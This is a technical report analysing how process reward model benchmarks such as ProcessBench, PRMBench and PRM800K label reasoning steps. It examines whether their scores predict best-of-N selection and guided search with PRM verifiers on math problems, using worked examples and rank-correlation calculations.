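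The 84% figure does not establish a human ceiling on the MATH subset, partly because each annotation helped decide the label it is compared with. When the first three experts agree, all three match the label by definition, although a fourth might have disagreed. An expert who had no vote would probably match the label less often.

The calculation also leaves out the discarded solutions, where no answer got more than two of five votes. About 86% of annotations match the label across all the retained cases. If the discarded solutions are included and the most popular answer is treated as the label, the figure drops to at most 68%.

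The third reason works in the other direction. Each label requires three experts to agree, so one expert's mistake rarely decides it, and a verifier that makes fewer mistakes than an individual expert can score above 84%. The figure is useful mainly as a sign of how much individual experts differ, even on the cases they eventually settled.

### PRM800K's quality checks

Lightman and colleagues give less information about agreement. Before the main phase of labelling, every labeller had to complete 30 quality-control questions, for which the researchers had marked the steps that could reasonably be called incorrect. Only labellers who agreed with these gold labels at least 75% of the time could continue. The team then mixed 10 to 20 more such problems into each of the ten rounds, removed labellers whose work had declined too much, and used common mistakes to prepare teaching material.

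The 75% was an entry requirement, not a measure of the finished dataset's accuracy. Most labellers may have scored well above it, and the later checks should have removed some of the weakest. But the test had only 30 questions, so if the team counted agreement by question, a labeller who would be right 65% of the time in the long run had about a one in eight chance of passing. The paper doesn't report how often two labellers agreed on the same solution, so its figures can't be compared directly with ProcessBench's.

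An example in the appendix of Lightman and colleagues' paper shows how close a decision about the first error can be. The problem is to find an odd integer t between 0 and 23 for which t + 2 is the inverse of t modulo 23. The solution correctly rewrites t(t + 2) as t(t − 21), and step 8 is the remark that this looks simpler because it is a difference of two multiples of t. Step 9 is presented as factoring out t, but it wrongly changes t(t − 21) to t(1 − 21). Lightman and colleagues call the justification in step 8 "strange" but place the error at step 9, as did their PRM. A stricter labeller could have marked step 8 as the first error, because the instructions allow a negative label for a step that is merely unreasonable.

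### Neutral labels

Lightman and colleagues included a neutral label in PRM800K for doubtful steps like this one, so that they could put off deciding how to handle ambiguity until they used the PRM. They trained the PRM to predict all three labels, then tried counting neutral steps as correct and as incorrect.

Whether neutral steps count as correct can change which step is the first error. If a labeller marks four steps as positive, neutral, positive and negative, the first error is at step 4 when neutral counts as correct and at step 2 when it doesn't. A solution with one neutral step and no negative ones changes from correct to flawed when neutral counts as an error.

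Counting neutral steps as correct rather than incorrect made almost no difference to how often OpenAI's PRM selected a correct answer. When the team multiplied the step scores, the PRM solved 78.2% of the 500 test problems with neutral steps counted as correct and 77.4% with them counted as incorrect, a difference of four problems. When the team used the lowest step score instead, counting them as incorrect was better by one problem. Final answers are therefore a poor guide to which treatment is right. The treatment matters much more on a benchmark that tests whether a verifier finds a particular step.

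Zheng and colleagues merged PRM800K's positive and neutral labels before training their PRM on it. This suits ProcessBench, where a step that merely fails to make progress isn't an error.

### A cosine product with eight "wrong" steps

In PRMBench, GPT-4o's labels don't always separate false steps from pointless ones. Song and colleagues print a test case that they describe as representative, together with the scores that four verifiers gave to each step. The problem is to compute:

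x = (1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8)

The solution correctly reduces the expression to sin²(π/8) sin²(3π/8). The rest is easy. Since sin(3π/8) equals cos(π/8), and sin(π/8) cos(π/8) is half of sin(π/4), or √2/4, squaring gives 1/8. The altered solution instead uses an unnecessary formula for adding sines.

| Step | What the solution does | PRMBench label | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
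| 1–7 | Reduces x to sin²(π/8) sin²(3π/8) and turns to the sines | Correct | Yes |
| 8 | Proposes the formula for the sum of sines | Wrong | The formula is a poor choice for a product |
| 9 | States sin a + sin b = 2 sin((a + b)/2) cos((a − b)/2) | Wrong | Yes |
| 10 | Applies it to sin π/8 + sin 3π/8 | Wrong | Yes |
| 11 | Simplifies the angles to π/4 and −π/8 | Wrong | Yes |
| 12 | Replaces the result with 2 × 1 × √2/2 | Wrong | No, the sum is about 1.31, not 1.41 |
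| 13 | Simplifies this to √2 | Wrong | The arithmetic is right, but √2 is not the sum |
| 14 | Says that this doesn't help with the product | Wrong | Yes |
| 15 | Concludes that x = 1/8 | Wrong | Yes, but the solution never derives it |
| 16 | Says that the mistake didn't change x | Correct | Yes |

The labels mark steps 8 to 15 as wrong, although the first false equation is in step 12. According to the paper's own error analysis, only steps 8 to 13 should be marked wrong. The note published with the case attributes the correct result to "fortunate errors", but the solution gets 1/8 without using the false value √2.

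Which steps are wrong depends on the rule:

- If a step is wrong when it states something false, only steps 12 and 13 are wrong.
- If a step is wrong when it doesn't help, steps 8 to 14 are wrong. Step 15 isn't, since it gives the answer. A strict reader could add step 3, which only restates the problem, and step 16.
- If only the first error counts, as in ProcessBench, the answer is step 12. An annotator who considers the choice of an irrelevant formula a logical error would mark step 8.

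Under PRM800K's rules, a labeller would probably mark steps 9 to 11 as neutral because they are correct but make no progress. Labelling would then stop at step 12, or at step 8 if the labeller found the proposal unreasonable. None of these rules produces the published labels, in which everything connected with the detour seems to count as wrong, including the remark that it was a detour.

The choice of rule changes which verifier looks best. The next table counts how many of the 16 steps each verifier judged correctly under three sets of labels. A step counts as flagged if a PRM scores it below 50 or a critic scores it at zero or less. These thresholds reproduce the accuracies published for the case.

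| Verifier | Published labels | Only false steps wrong (12 and 13) | Only unhelpful steps wrong (8 to 14) | First step flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 | 9 | 14 | 8 |
| Gemini-2.0-thinking | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 9 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | 8 | 12 | 7 | 15 |

GPT-4o ranks first under the published labels but last when only false steps count as wrong, while ReasonEval-7B rises from third to first. ReasonEval-7B's score drops below 50 at step 4, which is a false alarm, and next at step 12, which contains the first false equation. If step 8 also counted as false, ReasonEval-7B would still rank first and GPT-4o last.

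Song and colleagues take the case as evidence that most of the verifiers miss wrong steps, and they describe GPT-4o's scores as relatively accurate. They count the high scores that the two PRMs gave to steps 9, 10 and 11 among these failures, but those steps are true. Math-Shepherd's PRM did wrongly pass steps 12 and 13, with scores of 73.8. A perfect detector of false statements would flag only those two steps and agree with the published labels on 10 of the 16 steps.

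GPT-4o may have done well here because it judged the steps by the same loose idea of a wrong step that it had used to label them. One case can't establish this or show how common such labels are in PRMBench, but it does show that a low score can come from a difference in labelling rules.

### What the human check covered

Volunteers checked 10% of PRMBench and approved over 92% of the modifications. They judged each altered solution as a whole, approving it if it was plausible, wrong, and had an error of the intended type, so the approval rate doesn't measure how many step labels are correct. In a separate question, they found that over 98% of the altered solutions differed from the originals.

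The cosine case could pass this check easily. It contains a false equation, the detour is a mistake a student might make, and the solution differs from the original. The instructions didn't ask for confirmation of each step's label, so the volunteers could approve the case without noticing that five or six true steps are labeled "wrong". If cases across the benchmark failed the check at the same rate, about 500 of the 6,216 would contain an unsuitable modification, not counting those with a suitable modification but some incorrect step labels.

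The human score of 83.8 offers a little more evidence, because those volunteers did judge individual steps. The missing 16 points could come from volunteers' mistakes, wrong labels, or both, and with only one volunteer for each category, the results can't separate the two. A second volunteer on the same cases would have helped, because the labels most likely to be wrong are those that two people independently disagree with in the same way.

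### Correct steps and steps that can still succeed

Monte Carlo labelling applies yet another rule to the cosine case, since a step's label is based on whether completions from it reach the right answer. After step 13, a model could abandon the detour, go back to the product of sines and get 1/8. If it did so in even one of eight completions, every step up to that point would get a positive hard label, including the false equation in step 12.

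A Monte Carlo label records whether a step can still lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. A language model that checks each step directly should come closer to judging correctness. Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions where such a judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on the first error, and about 40% passed. In a later experiment with 3 million solutions, half passed, so these two widely used ways of labelling steps still disagreed on the other half. The share that passes evidently depends on the material.

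Fewer than half of the Monte Carlo labels may actually have been wrong, because the filter requires an exact match and the judge can be the one that erred. For example, two labellers who were each right about 63% of the time, and who never made the same mistake, would agree on 40% of solutions. Labels that match can also be wrong, since the judge and the completing models were all Qwen models and may make some of the same mistakes.

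The PRM trained on the surviving 40% still did much better on ProcessBench than the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels. Hard and soft labels gave similar results on the unfiltered data, but hard labels were substantially better on the filtered data. Zhang and colleagues argue that soft labels give many correct steps a value below 1, which makes it harder for the PRM to learn to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones.

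Both this filter and ProcessBench's discard rule remove solutions whose first error is in dispute. If a PRM is trained on the filtered data and tested on ProcessBench, few such solutions appear in either dataset, so its score may be a poor guide to how it handles them.

### PRM800K as the gold standard

Recent work still uses PRM800K's labels to judge other labelling methods. In January 2026, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. Seven Qwen models supplied the completions, and the hard labels matched the human ones for 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, depending on the model. Larger models didn't produce better labels. A base model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 65.5%, while a general model with 32 billion reached 63.1%.

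A likely reason is that stronger models more often recover from an earlier mistake. The researchers therefore had a language model check whether each successful completion explicitly corrected the step under test, and they counted those that did as failures. This raised agreement with the human labels to between 66.7% and 71.0%, depending on the models used.

These percentages are more useful for comparing the methods with each other than for judging any one method on its own. In PRM800K as a whole, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, so if the test steps had the same mix, a method that marked every step as correct would beat all of these results. Mistakes in the human labels also keep even a perfect method below 100%, and OpenAI's screening threshold doesn't show how far below. Neutral steps, such as true but pointless ones, add more uncertainty because they can count for or against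 a method depending on how the tester converts three labels into two.

ProcessBench provides a separate check, because different people labelled it under different rules. The researchers trained PRMs on the same 128,000 solutions with different labels. The PRM with ordinary Monte Carlo labels had an average F1 of 30.4, and the one with corrected labels had 44.3 (the accuracies published for it imply about 47). A further version, which repeatedly replaced training labels that differed strongly from its own predictions, reached 57.4. The gains can't come from problem overlap, since all three PRMs trained on the same problems. They suggest that the corrected labels are closer to what ProcessBench's experts mean by an error, not just to the habits of OpenAI's labellers.

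### Auditing the labels

Apart from the comparisons with PRM800K's test labels, the evidence above comes from the teams that built the datasets. In an independent audit, new annotators would label a random sample without seeing the existing labels. About 400 cases would be enough to estimate an error rate of around 10% to within three percentage points.

The most informative audit of ProcessBench would give half of the new experts the reference solutions and withhold them from the rest. If the experts without reference solutions placed the first error later, or found no error where the others found one, the reference solutions had probably influenced the original labels. The audit should also include some of the discarded solutions and ask the experts to explain their choices. Their explanations would show how many of the disputes are about mathematics and how many are about the standard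 of proof.

An audit of PRMBench would need to check every step. At 13.4 steps per case, each annotator would make about 5,400 judgements for 400 cases. If annotators answered separately whether each step is true, whether it follows from the previous steps and whether it helps, the auditors could recalculate each verifier's score under different rules, as in the cosine example.

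## Whether benchmark scores track best-of-N selection

Many developers use a PRM only to choose among finished answers. If ProcessBench F1 or PRMScore predicted how well a PRM does this, PRMs with higher benchmark scores would choose correct answers more often. However, the benchmarks require a PRM's step scores to fall on the correct side of a threshold, while best-of-N selection has no threshold and only requires the scores to rank several solutions to the same problem.

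### Seven PRMs choosing among eight answers

Song and colleagues had seven PRMs choose among eight solutions that QwQ-32B-Preview wrote for each problem, and reported the accuracy of the chosen answers on MATH and OlympiadBench. They multiplied the step scores to get one score per solution. To compare the resulting accuracies with PRMScore, they used Somers' D, a statistic based on pairs of models. A pair agrees if the model with the higher PRMScore also selects better, and disagrees if it selects worse:

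D = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (pairs with different PRMScores)

Three of the seven PRMs are enough to show the calculation.

| PRM | PRMScore | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.0 | 74.3 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 72.7 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 75.1 |

Skywork's PRM ranks first on both PRMScore and best-of-N selection, so both of its pairs agree. ReasonEval-7B has a higher PRMScore than Math-Shepherd's PRM but does worse at selection, so that pair disagrees. D is therefore (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. It would be 1 if the two rankings were identical and −1 if one were the reverse of the other.

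For all seven PRMs, D is −0.05. Seven models make 21 pairs, and the two rankings agree on 10 and disagree on 11, which is as close to zero as D can get without ties. PRMScore was therefore no better than chance at predicting which of two PRMs would be better at selecting answers. Song and colleagues conclude that PRMs that are good at choosing correct answers can still be poor at detecting faulty steps.

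A D of −0.05 from seven models is weak evidence that the two abilities are unrelated. If they were unrelated, D would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so a fairly strong relationship could also produce a value near zero. D also depends heavily on the threshold chosen for one model. Skywork-PRM-7B has an older PRMScore of 36.2, probably from a different threshold. Using it instead of 65.1 would lower D to −0.52, although the PRM would choose the same answers.

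The selection accuracies also fall in a narrow range, from 72.7 to 75.1, with a standard deviation of 0.81, compared with 6.40 for PRMScore. Song and colleagues count PRMScore's wider spread in PRMBench's favour because it separates the models more clearly, but a wider spread doesn't make a measure more accurate. The narrow spread in selection accuracy also weakens any correlation with PRMScore, because random variation makes up more of the differences. If sampling a new set of eight solutions typically moved a PRM's accuracy by 0.6 points, this noise would account for about 55% of the variance among the seven accuracies. Even if PRMScore predicted the noise-free accuracies perfectly, its Pearson correlation with the measured ones would then be only about 0.67.

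Best-of-N results tend to be close together because many problems don't test the verifier. If all eight solutions are right or all eight are wrong, the PRM's choice doesn't affect the result. PRMs can differ only on problems with a mixture of right and wrong answers.

Majority voting reached only 56.1% in the experiment, far below the weakest PRM, which is hard to explain because majority voting is a strong baseline in most comparisons. Perhaps many of QwQ's long responses ended before they reached an answer. A PRM could then gain a great deal just by avoiding unfinished responses, and the accuracies would be weak evidence of its ability to judge reasoning.

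### One base model, four sources of labels

The PRMs in that experiment differ in their base models, training data and training methods. Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on step labels from four sources. ProcessBench results for these PRMs appeared earlier, and the table below adds their accuracy in choosing among eight solutions by the same Qwen model. This accuracy is averaged over seven test sets: GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math, GaoKao 2023 En, College Math and the science and mathematics part of MMLU.

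| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 average | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgements, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human labels, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Math-Shepherd's data comes last on both best-of-8 selection and ProcessBench F1. The other three sources rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Monte Carlo labels on Qwen's data give the best selection but the lowest F1 of the three, and human labels give the reverse. A developer would therefore choose different data depending on which measure they relied on. On best-of-8, none of the four sources beats majority voting, which scores 66.2 without a verifier.

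The reversal in selection is much less certain than the differences in F1. Qwen's Monte Carlo labels lead the human labels by 1.0 point on average, but most of that lead comes from Minerva Math, where they are ahead by 4.8 points, or 13 of 272 problems. On the other six sets the average lead is less than 0.4 points, and on OlympiadBench the human labels are slightly ahead. Minerva Math also accounts for about two thirds of the Monte Carlo labels' lead over the language model's judgements.

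An earlier trial in the same paper gives some idea of how much selection scores can vary for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues trained two PRMs on their full Monte Carlo dataset, one with hard labels and one with soft labels. Both averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench but scored 65.5 and 64.4 in best-of-8 selection. This 1.1-point difference is larger than the one between Monte Carlo and human labels in the table.

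The controlled comparison therefore shows that F1 can rise substantially (by 16 points when human labels replace Monte Carlo labels) without improving best-of-N selection. The evidence that this gain makes selection worse is weaker.

### Eleven PRMs on ProcessBench

Zhang and colleagues also tested eleven finished PRMs on both measures. They did not publish correlations between the two, so the correlations given here were calculated from their results for this report. The table's three selection columns differ only in how step scores are converted into one score for the whole solution.

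| PRM | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8, product | Best-of-8, minimum | Best-of-8, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 67.6 | 67.1 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 64.9 | 65.6 | 64.7 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 36.4 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 64.1 |
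| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 31.3 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 58.9 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 31.2 | 61.6 | 62.5 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 28.9 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 65.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 63.9 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | 64.9 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Spearman's rank correlation suits these results because it uses only the order of the models. For n models without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

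where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With product scoring, the squared differences add up to 101.5, which gives 0.54, or 0.53 after a small correction for ties. The two PRMs that the Qwen team released, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, rank first and second on both measures and account for much of this. Without them, the correlation among the remaining nine is 0.14.

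ProcessBench F1 distinguishes the two PRMs that select best from the rest, but it is almost no help in choosing among the rest, whose F1 ranges from 26.6 to 56.5. However, leaving out the two best models also removes most of the variation in selection accuracy, which lowers a correlation even when the relationship is real.

Eleven models are too few to settle the question. The approximate 95% interval around the correlation of 0.53 runs from −0.1 to 0.9, and the interval for the nine models runs from −0.6 to 0.7. The correlation can also depend heavily on a single model. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B has the lowest F1 but ties for third place in selection, and it contributes more than half of the sum of squared rank differences. The correlation among the other ten models is 0.77.

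The models aren't independent either, since the list includes two from Skywork, two from RLHFlow, two EurusPRMs and four from the Qwen team. A study would need about 29 unrelated PRMs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

### Product, minimum or last step

The choice of scoring rule can decide which solution wins. Suppose that a PRM gives these step scores to three solutions to the same problem:

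| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.95, 0.70, 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.99, 0.40, 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The product of the step scores selects B because A's product falls a little at each of its six steps. The minimum selects A, which has no weak step. The last step's score selects C, even though C's second step is probably wrong. All three methods use the same step judgements, so the verifier's ProcessBench F1 would be the same for each.

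The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, the last score gives little information about earlier mistakes, so the product or the minimum makes more sense. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels instead learns to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from the current point. Zhang and colleagues argue that its last score reflects the whole solution, and that multiplying its scores would count the same uncertainty several times.

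Their results only partly support this. The Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd's data does best with the last step's score (65.4, compared with 64.3 for the product), which fits the argument. But Math-Shepherd's own PRM does slightly better with the minimum, and both RLHFlow models, which also use Monte Carlo labels, do better with the product. For RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, using the last step's score instead lowers the result by 1.8 points.

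The scoring rule can also reverse a comparison between training sets. The PRM trained on PRM800K scores 0.6 points higher than the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data with the product of the step scores, but 0.7 points lower with the last step's score.

The next table repeats the rank correlation with each rule, and with solutions written by Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct as well as by the 7-billion-parameter model.

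| Policy model | Scoring rule | All eleven PRMs | Without the two released PRMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Product | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 7B | Minimum | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 7B | Last step | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 72B | Product | 0.37 | −0.17 |
| 72B | Minimum | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 72B | Last step | 0.66 | 0.37 |

The product gives the weakest correlation for both policy models. For the smaller one, the main reason is again RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, which ranks joint third in selection with the product but eighth with the minimum and ninth with the last step's score. All six correlations for the full set are positive, but they aren't six independent confirmations because they come from the same eleven PRMs. By choosing the rule, the policy model and the list of PRMs, a researcher could report a correlation as low as −0.17 or as high as 0.74 from these data.

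Critic models have a similar problem when their step judgements are used to choose a solution. Zhang and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview mark each step as correct or incorrect, then selected the solution with the highest share of correct steps. This scored 65.3, below majority voting, even though QwQ's ProcessBench F1 is 71.5. Every solution with all its steps marked correct gets the same 100%, so this method often can't separate the leading candidates. When QwQ instead compared solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament, its accuracy rose to 67.6, matching Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

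### The argument that best-of-N is the faulty measure

Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to faults in best-of-N selection. Their first objection is that a PRM can lose points by rejecting a flawed solution with a correct answer, as the 16/64 example illustrated.

A perfect verifier would reject right answers reached through faulty reasoning, but it would also reject every wrong answer, because a solution with a wrong answer always contains an error. If at least one candidate is sound throughout, the verifier would choose a sound one and get the answer right. It could lose accuracy only on problems where every right answer among the candidates came from faulty reasoning. Such problems should be rare on MATH, where most of the eight candidates are usually right, but could be common at olympiad level, where there may be only one or two right answers.

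The harm is greater for real PRMs because they miss many errors. A PRM might flag an unjustified claim in a solution with the right answer but miss a subtle error in one with the wrong answer. It would then do worse at selecting the right answer than a PRM that flagged neither problem and ranked the solutions by other features.

The second objection is that most PRMs don't detect these flaws, so their selection results overstate how accurately they assess steps. On ProcessBench's flawed solutions with correct answers, the two released PRMs located the error in 53.9% (7 billion parameters) and 58.1% (72 billion) of cases, averaged over the four subsets. The other nine PRMs located it in 3.8% to 38.2%.

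These figures also raise a problem for the argument. The two PRMs that catch the most flawed solutions with correct answers also select best. If best-of-N seriously penalised good step judgement, the penalty should have been largest for these two. But they also had better training data than the other nine, and one is a much larger model, so these advantages could have outweighed a penalty.

The third objection is that some PRMs' overall scores may depend more on the answer than on the reasoning, much as an ORM's do. EurusPRM-Stage1, EurusPRM-Stage2, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B each give their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of responses. In a seven-step solution, this would happen by chance only about 14% of the time. The lowest step score largely determines the overall score, whether that is the product of the step scores or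 their minimum.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this shift to developers optimising their PRMs for best-of-N. The training data is a simpler explanation in at least three of the four cases. The EurusPRMs derive their step scores from a model trained on labels for whole responses, and Math-Shepherd's labels come from the final answers of sampled completions. PRMs trained this way would probably give the answer a lot of weight whatever test their developers used. The shift also did not help the EurusPRMs at best-of-N selection, where they rank last of the eleven.

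The objections do show that best-of-N can't replace a test of step judgement. Two PRMs with equal selection accuracy may differ greatly in how many faulty arguments they mark as correct, which matters to anyone who reads or reuses the reasoning.

### The argument that selection is what counts

A developer who only wants more right answers could reply that the F1 score has limited practical value for that purpose if 16 more points don't improve the chosen answers, however well the score measures step judgement.

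The best evidence for this view comes from an ORM, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B. Zhang and colleagues split solutions into separate instances so that it could score individual steps for ProcessBench. Its F1 is 38.9, half that of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. Yet in best-of-8 selection on the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions, it scores 68.9, only 0.4 points behind the PRM. On the 72-billion-parameter model's solutions, the ORM scores 70.8 and the PRM 70.7. With 64 candidates per problem and a partly different group of test sets, the ORM leads by 60.5 to 59.2. A verifier can evidently recognise right answers without being able to locate the errors in wrong solutions.

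Within a single PRM design, outcome labels can also contribute more to selection accuracy than step labels do. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* introduces a PRM that estimates, at each step, the chance that sound reasoning goes wrong and the chance that an earlier mistake is repaired. Chaining these estimates links every step to the final result, so the PRM can learn from outcome labels as well as step labels. Its training data combines a fifth of PRM800K with a larger set of outcome labels. The researchers then removed each source in turn and measured selection accuracy, averaged over six policy models and candidate counts from 8 to 128.

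| Training labels | Best-of-N accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps and answers | 74.4 | 65.8 |
| Answers only | 74.2 | 56.2 |
| Steps only | 72.0 | 58.3 |

Removing the step labels lowered F1 by 9.6 points but the best-of-N score by only 0.2 points. Removing the answer labels lowered the best-of-N score by 2.4 points, so the PRM trained only on step labels selects worse than the one trained only on answer labels, even though its F1 is higher. Across this paper's seven variants of the PRM, including four that change its design, the rank correlation between F1 and best-of-N score is only about 0.23 (again a new calculation).

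In this paper, the benefit of selecting with a PRM also depended on the policy model. An ordinary PRM trained on the same step labels raised LLaMA3-70B's accuracy from 43.6% for a single answer to 57.2%, but lowered DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's from 51.6% to 46.0%, which is worse than choosing an answer at random. ProcessBench contains only solutions by Qwen and Llama models from 2024 or earlier, so its F1 does little to predict such a failure.

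Gadetsky and colleagues argue that a PRM can be useful without locating errors perfectly, and that a reward model's accuracy only partly indicates its value. Their unsupervised PRM has an average F1 of only about 48 on ProcessBench. In best-of-8 selection over MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, it averaged 60.1, compared with 60.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which has an F1 of 73.5. Skywork-PRM-7B had the highest average, 60.8, with an F1 of 42.1.

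All ten PRMs in this comparison scored between 60.0 and 60.8. The standard deviation between repeated runs on a single test set was as high as 2.2 points, so the order of the ten means very little. The unsupervised PRM selects about as well as the others in this setting, but that is not evidence that step judgement is irrelevant, because the test hardly separates any of the PRMs.

The scoring rule may be part of the reason. Gadetsky and colleagues scored each solution by its last step, which suits Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B poorly. On MATH, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, Zhang and colleagues found that this PRM leads the Math-Shepherd PRM by 4.8 points with the product of the step scores but by only 1.6 with the last step's score. In the newer comparison, the lead is 0.2 points.

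### A comparison with a strong correlation

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that benchmark scores and best-of-N results can agree. It introduces a way to reduce noise in Monte Carlo labels by adjusting for how often the labelling model can solve the problem. A model that solves a problem only a quarter of the time will often fail from a correct step, so the method divides the success rate from that step by the model's overall success rate on the problem, capped at 1.

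To test best-of-N selection, they ran every PRM again on one shared set of solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, ranking each solution by its lowest step score. Eleven of these PRMs also have a ProcessBench F1, and the rank correlation between their F1 scores and selection results is 0.83. It is still 0.74 without the two PRMs trained partly on judgements from much larger models. A correlation of 0.83 among eleven models is very unlikely to arise by chance, unlike the earlier 0.53.

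However, the eleven PRMs' selection scores differ little, ranging from 68.3 to 70.1, and majority voting scores 68.7. SCAN-Pro, the PRM trained on the larger of the new method's two datasets, ties with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B at 70.1, although its F1 is 59.1 and the Qwen PRM's is 73.5. F1 predicted selection rank fairly well, but a user could expect only a slight improvement from choosing a PRM with a higher F1.

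EurusPRM-Stage2 averages 69.2 in Ding and colleagues' results but 66.3 in Zhang and colleagues' results, although both used the same four test sets, policy model, number of candidates and scoring rule. This 2.9-point difference is larger than the whole range among the eleven PRMs. Sampling settings or the way each team ran the PRM may explain it. Combining selection accuracies from different papers is therefore unsafe, even though it would be the easiest way to assemble a larger sample of PRMs.

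### When the benchmark and the selection test share problems

Another weakness is that the benchmarks and the best-of-N tests share source datasets, which would tend to make the correlations too high. ProcessBench includes problems from GSM8K, MATH and OlympiadBench, which are also among the most popular test sets for best-of-N selection. All three are among the four sets that Ding and colleagues used and the seven that Zhang and colleagues used. PRMBench takes its problems from MATH, which makes up half of the selection test that Song and colleagues compared it with.

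A PRM whose base model has memorised many MATH answers could score higher on both the step-level benchmark and best-of-N selection. A correlation between the two scores would then not be evidence that skill at finding errors improves selection on new problems. Training on problems similar to the test problems can also raise both scores. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* trains its PRM on step labels from PRM800K and tests best-of-N selection only on MATH-500. PRM800K's training set excludes those 500 problems but contains others with the same subjects and style.

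Zhang and colleagues' results allow a rough check, because four of their seven selection tests don't supply problems for ProcessBench. The following correlations are for solutions by the 7-billion-parameter policy model, each scored by the product of its step scores.

| Selection tests | All eleven PRMs | Without the two released PRMs |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Minerva Math, GaoKao 2023 En, College Math, MMLU STEM | 0.49 | 0.07 |

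ProcessBench F1 predicts best-of-N selection better on test sets that share its problem sources, as expected if the models had memorised those problems or were familiar with them. But the gap is small for a sample of eleven models, and the two groups of test sets also differ in subject. The test sets from other sources include MMLU STEM and Minerva Math, which contain science questions, and a test of mathematical reasoning might predict selection less well on those anyway.

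The same check on the strong correlation in *SCAN* leaves only College Math, where the rank correlation is 0.16. The eleven PRMs' accuracies on that set are within 0.8 points of each other, so noise could hide almost any relationship. Most of the variation behind the 0.83 correlation comes from OlympiadBench, where accuracies range from 42.3 to 48.0. OlympiadBench also makes up a quarter of the ProcessBench average.

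## Experiments in which the verifier guides search step by step

In guided search, the PRM scores steps while the policy model is still generating solutions, and the search continues only the highest-scoring partial solutions. Best-of-N selection uses the PRM only after the policy model has finished its solutions. A misjudgement can do more damage in guided search, because the search never finishes the solutions it drops.

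### One round of beam search

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, called beams. In each round, the policy model writes several possible next steps for each beam, the PRM scores them all, and the search keeps the best few.

Suppose a search on the equation 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 keeps two beams and tries three next steps for each. One beam has expanded the left side, and the other has divided both sides by 3.

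| Beam so far | Next step | Correct? | PRM score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x − 6 = 2x + 5 | 3x = 2x + 11 | Yes | 0.97 | Yes |
| 3x − 6 = 2x + 5 | x − 6 = 5 | Yes | 0.96 | Yes |
| 3x − 6 = 2x + 5 | 3x = 2x − 1 | No | 0.08 | No |
| x − 2 = (2x + 5)/3 | x = (2x + 5)/3 + 2 | Yes | 0.94 | No |
| x − 2 = (2x + 5)/3 | x − 2 = 2x/3 + 5/3 | Yes | 0.93 | No |
| x − 2 = (2x + 5)/3 | x − 2 = 2x + 5/3 | No | 0.12 | No |

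Both survivors extend the first beam, so the search drops the second, even though that beam contained no mistake. The search then extends the two survivors and continues until they reach an answer. Greedy search is the simplest version, with only one beam.

### Ranking unfinished solutions

With a threshold of 0.5, the PRM in this example classifies all six steps correctly, but this rules out only two of them. The choice among the other four depends on score differences of a few hundredths, which don't affect ProcessBench F1 or PRMScore. Neither benchmark tests how a verifier ranks several continuations of the same partial solution.

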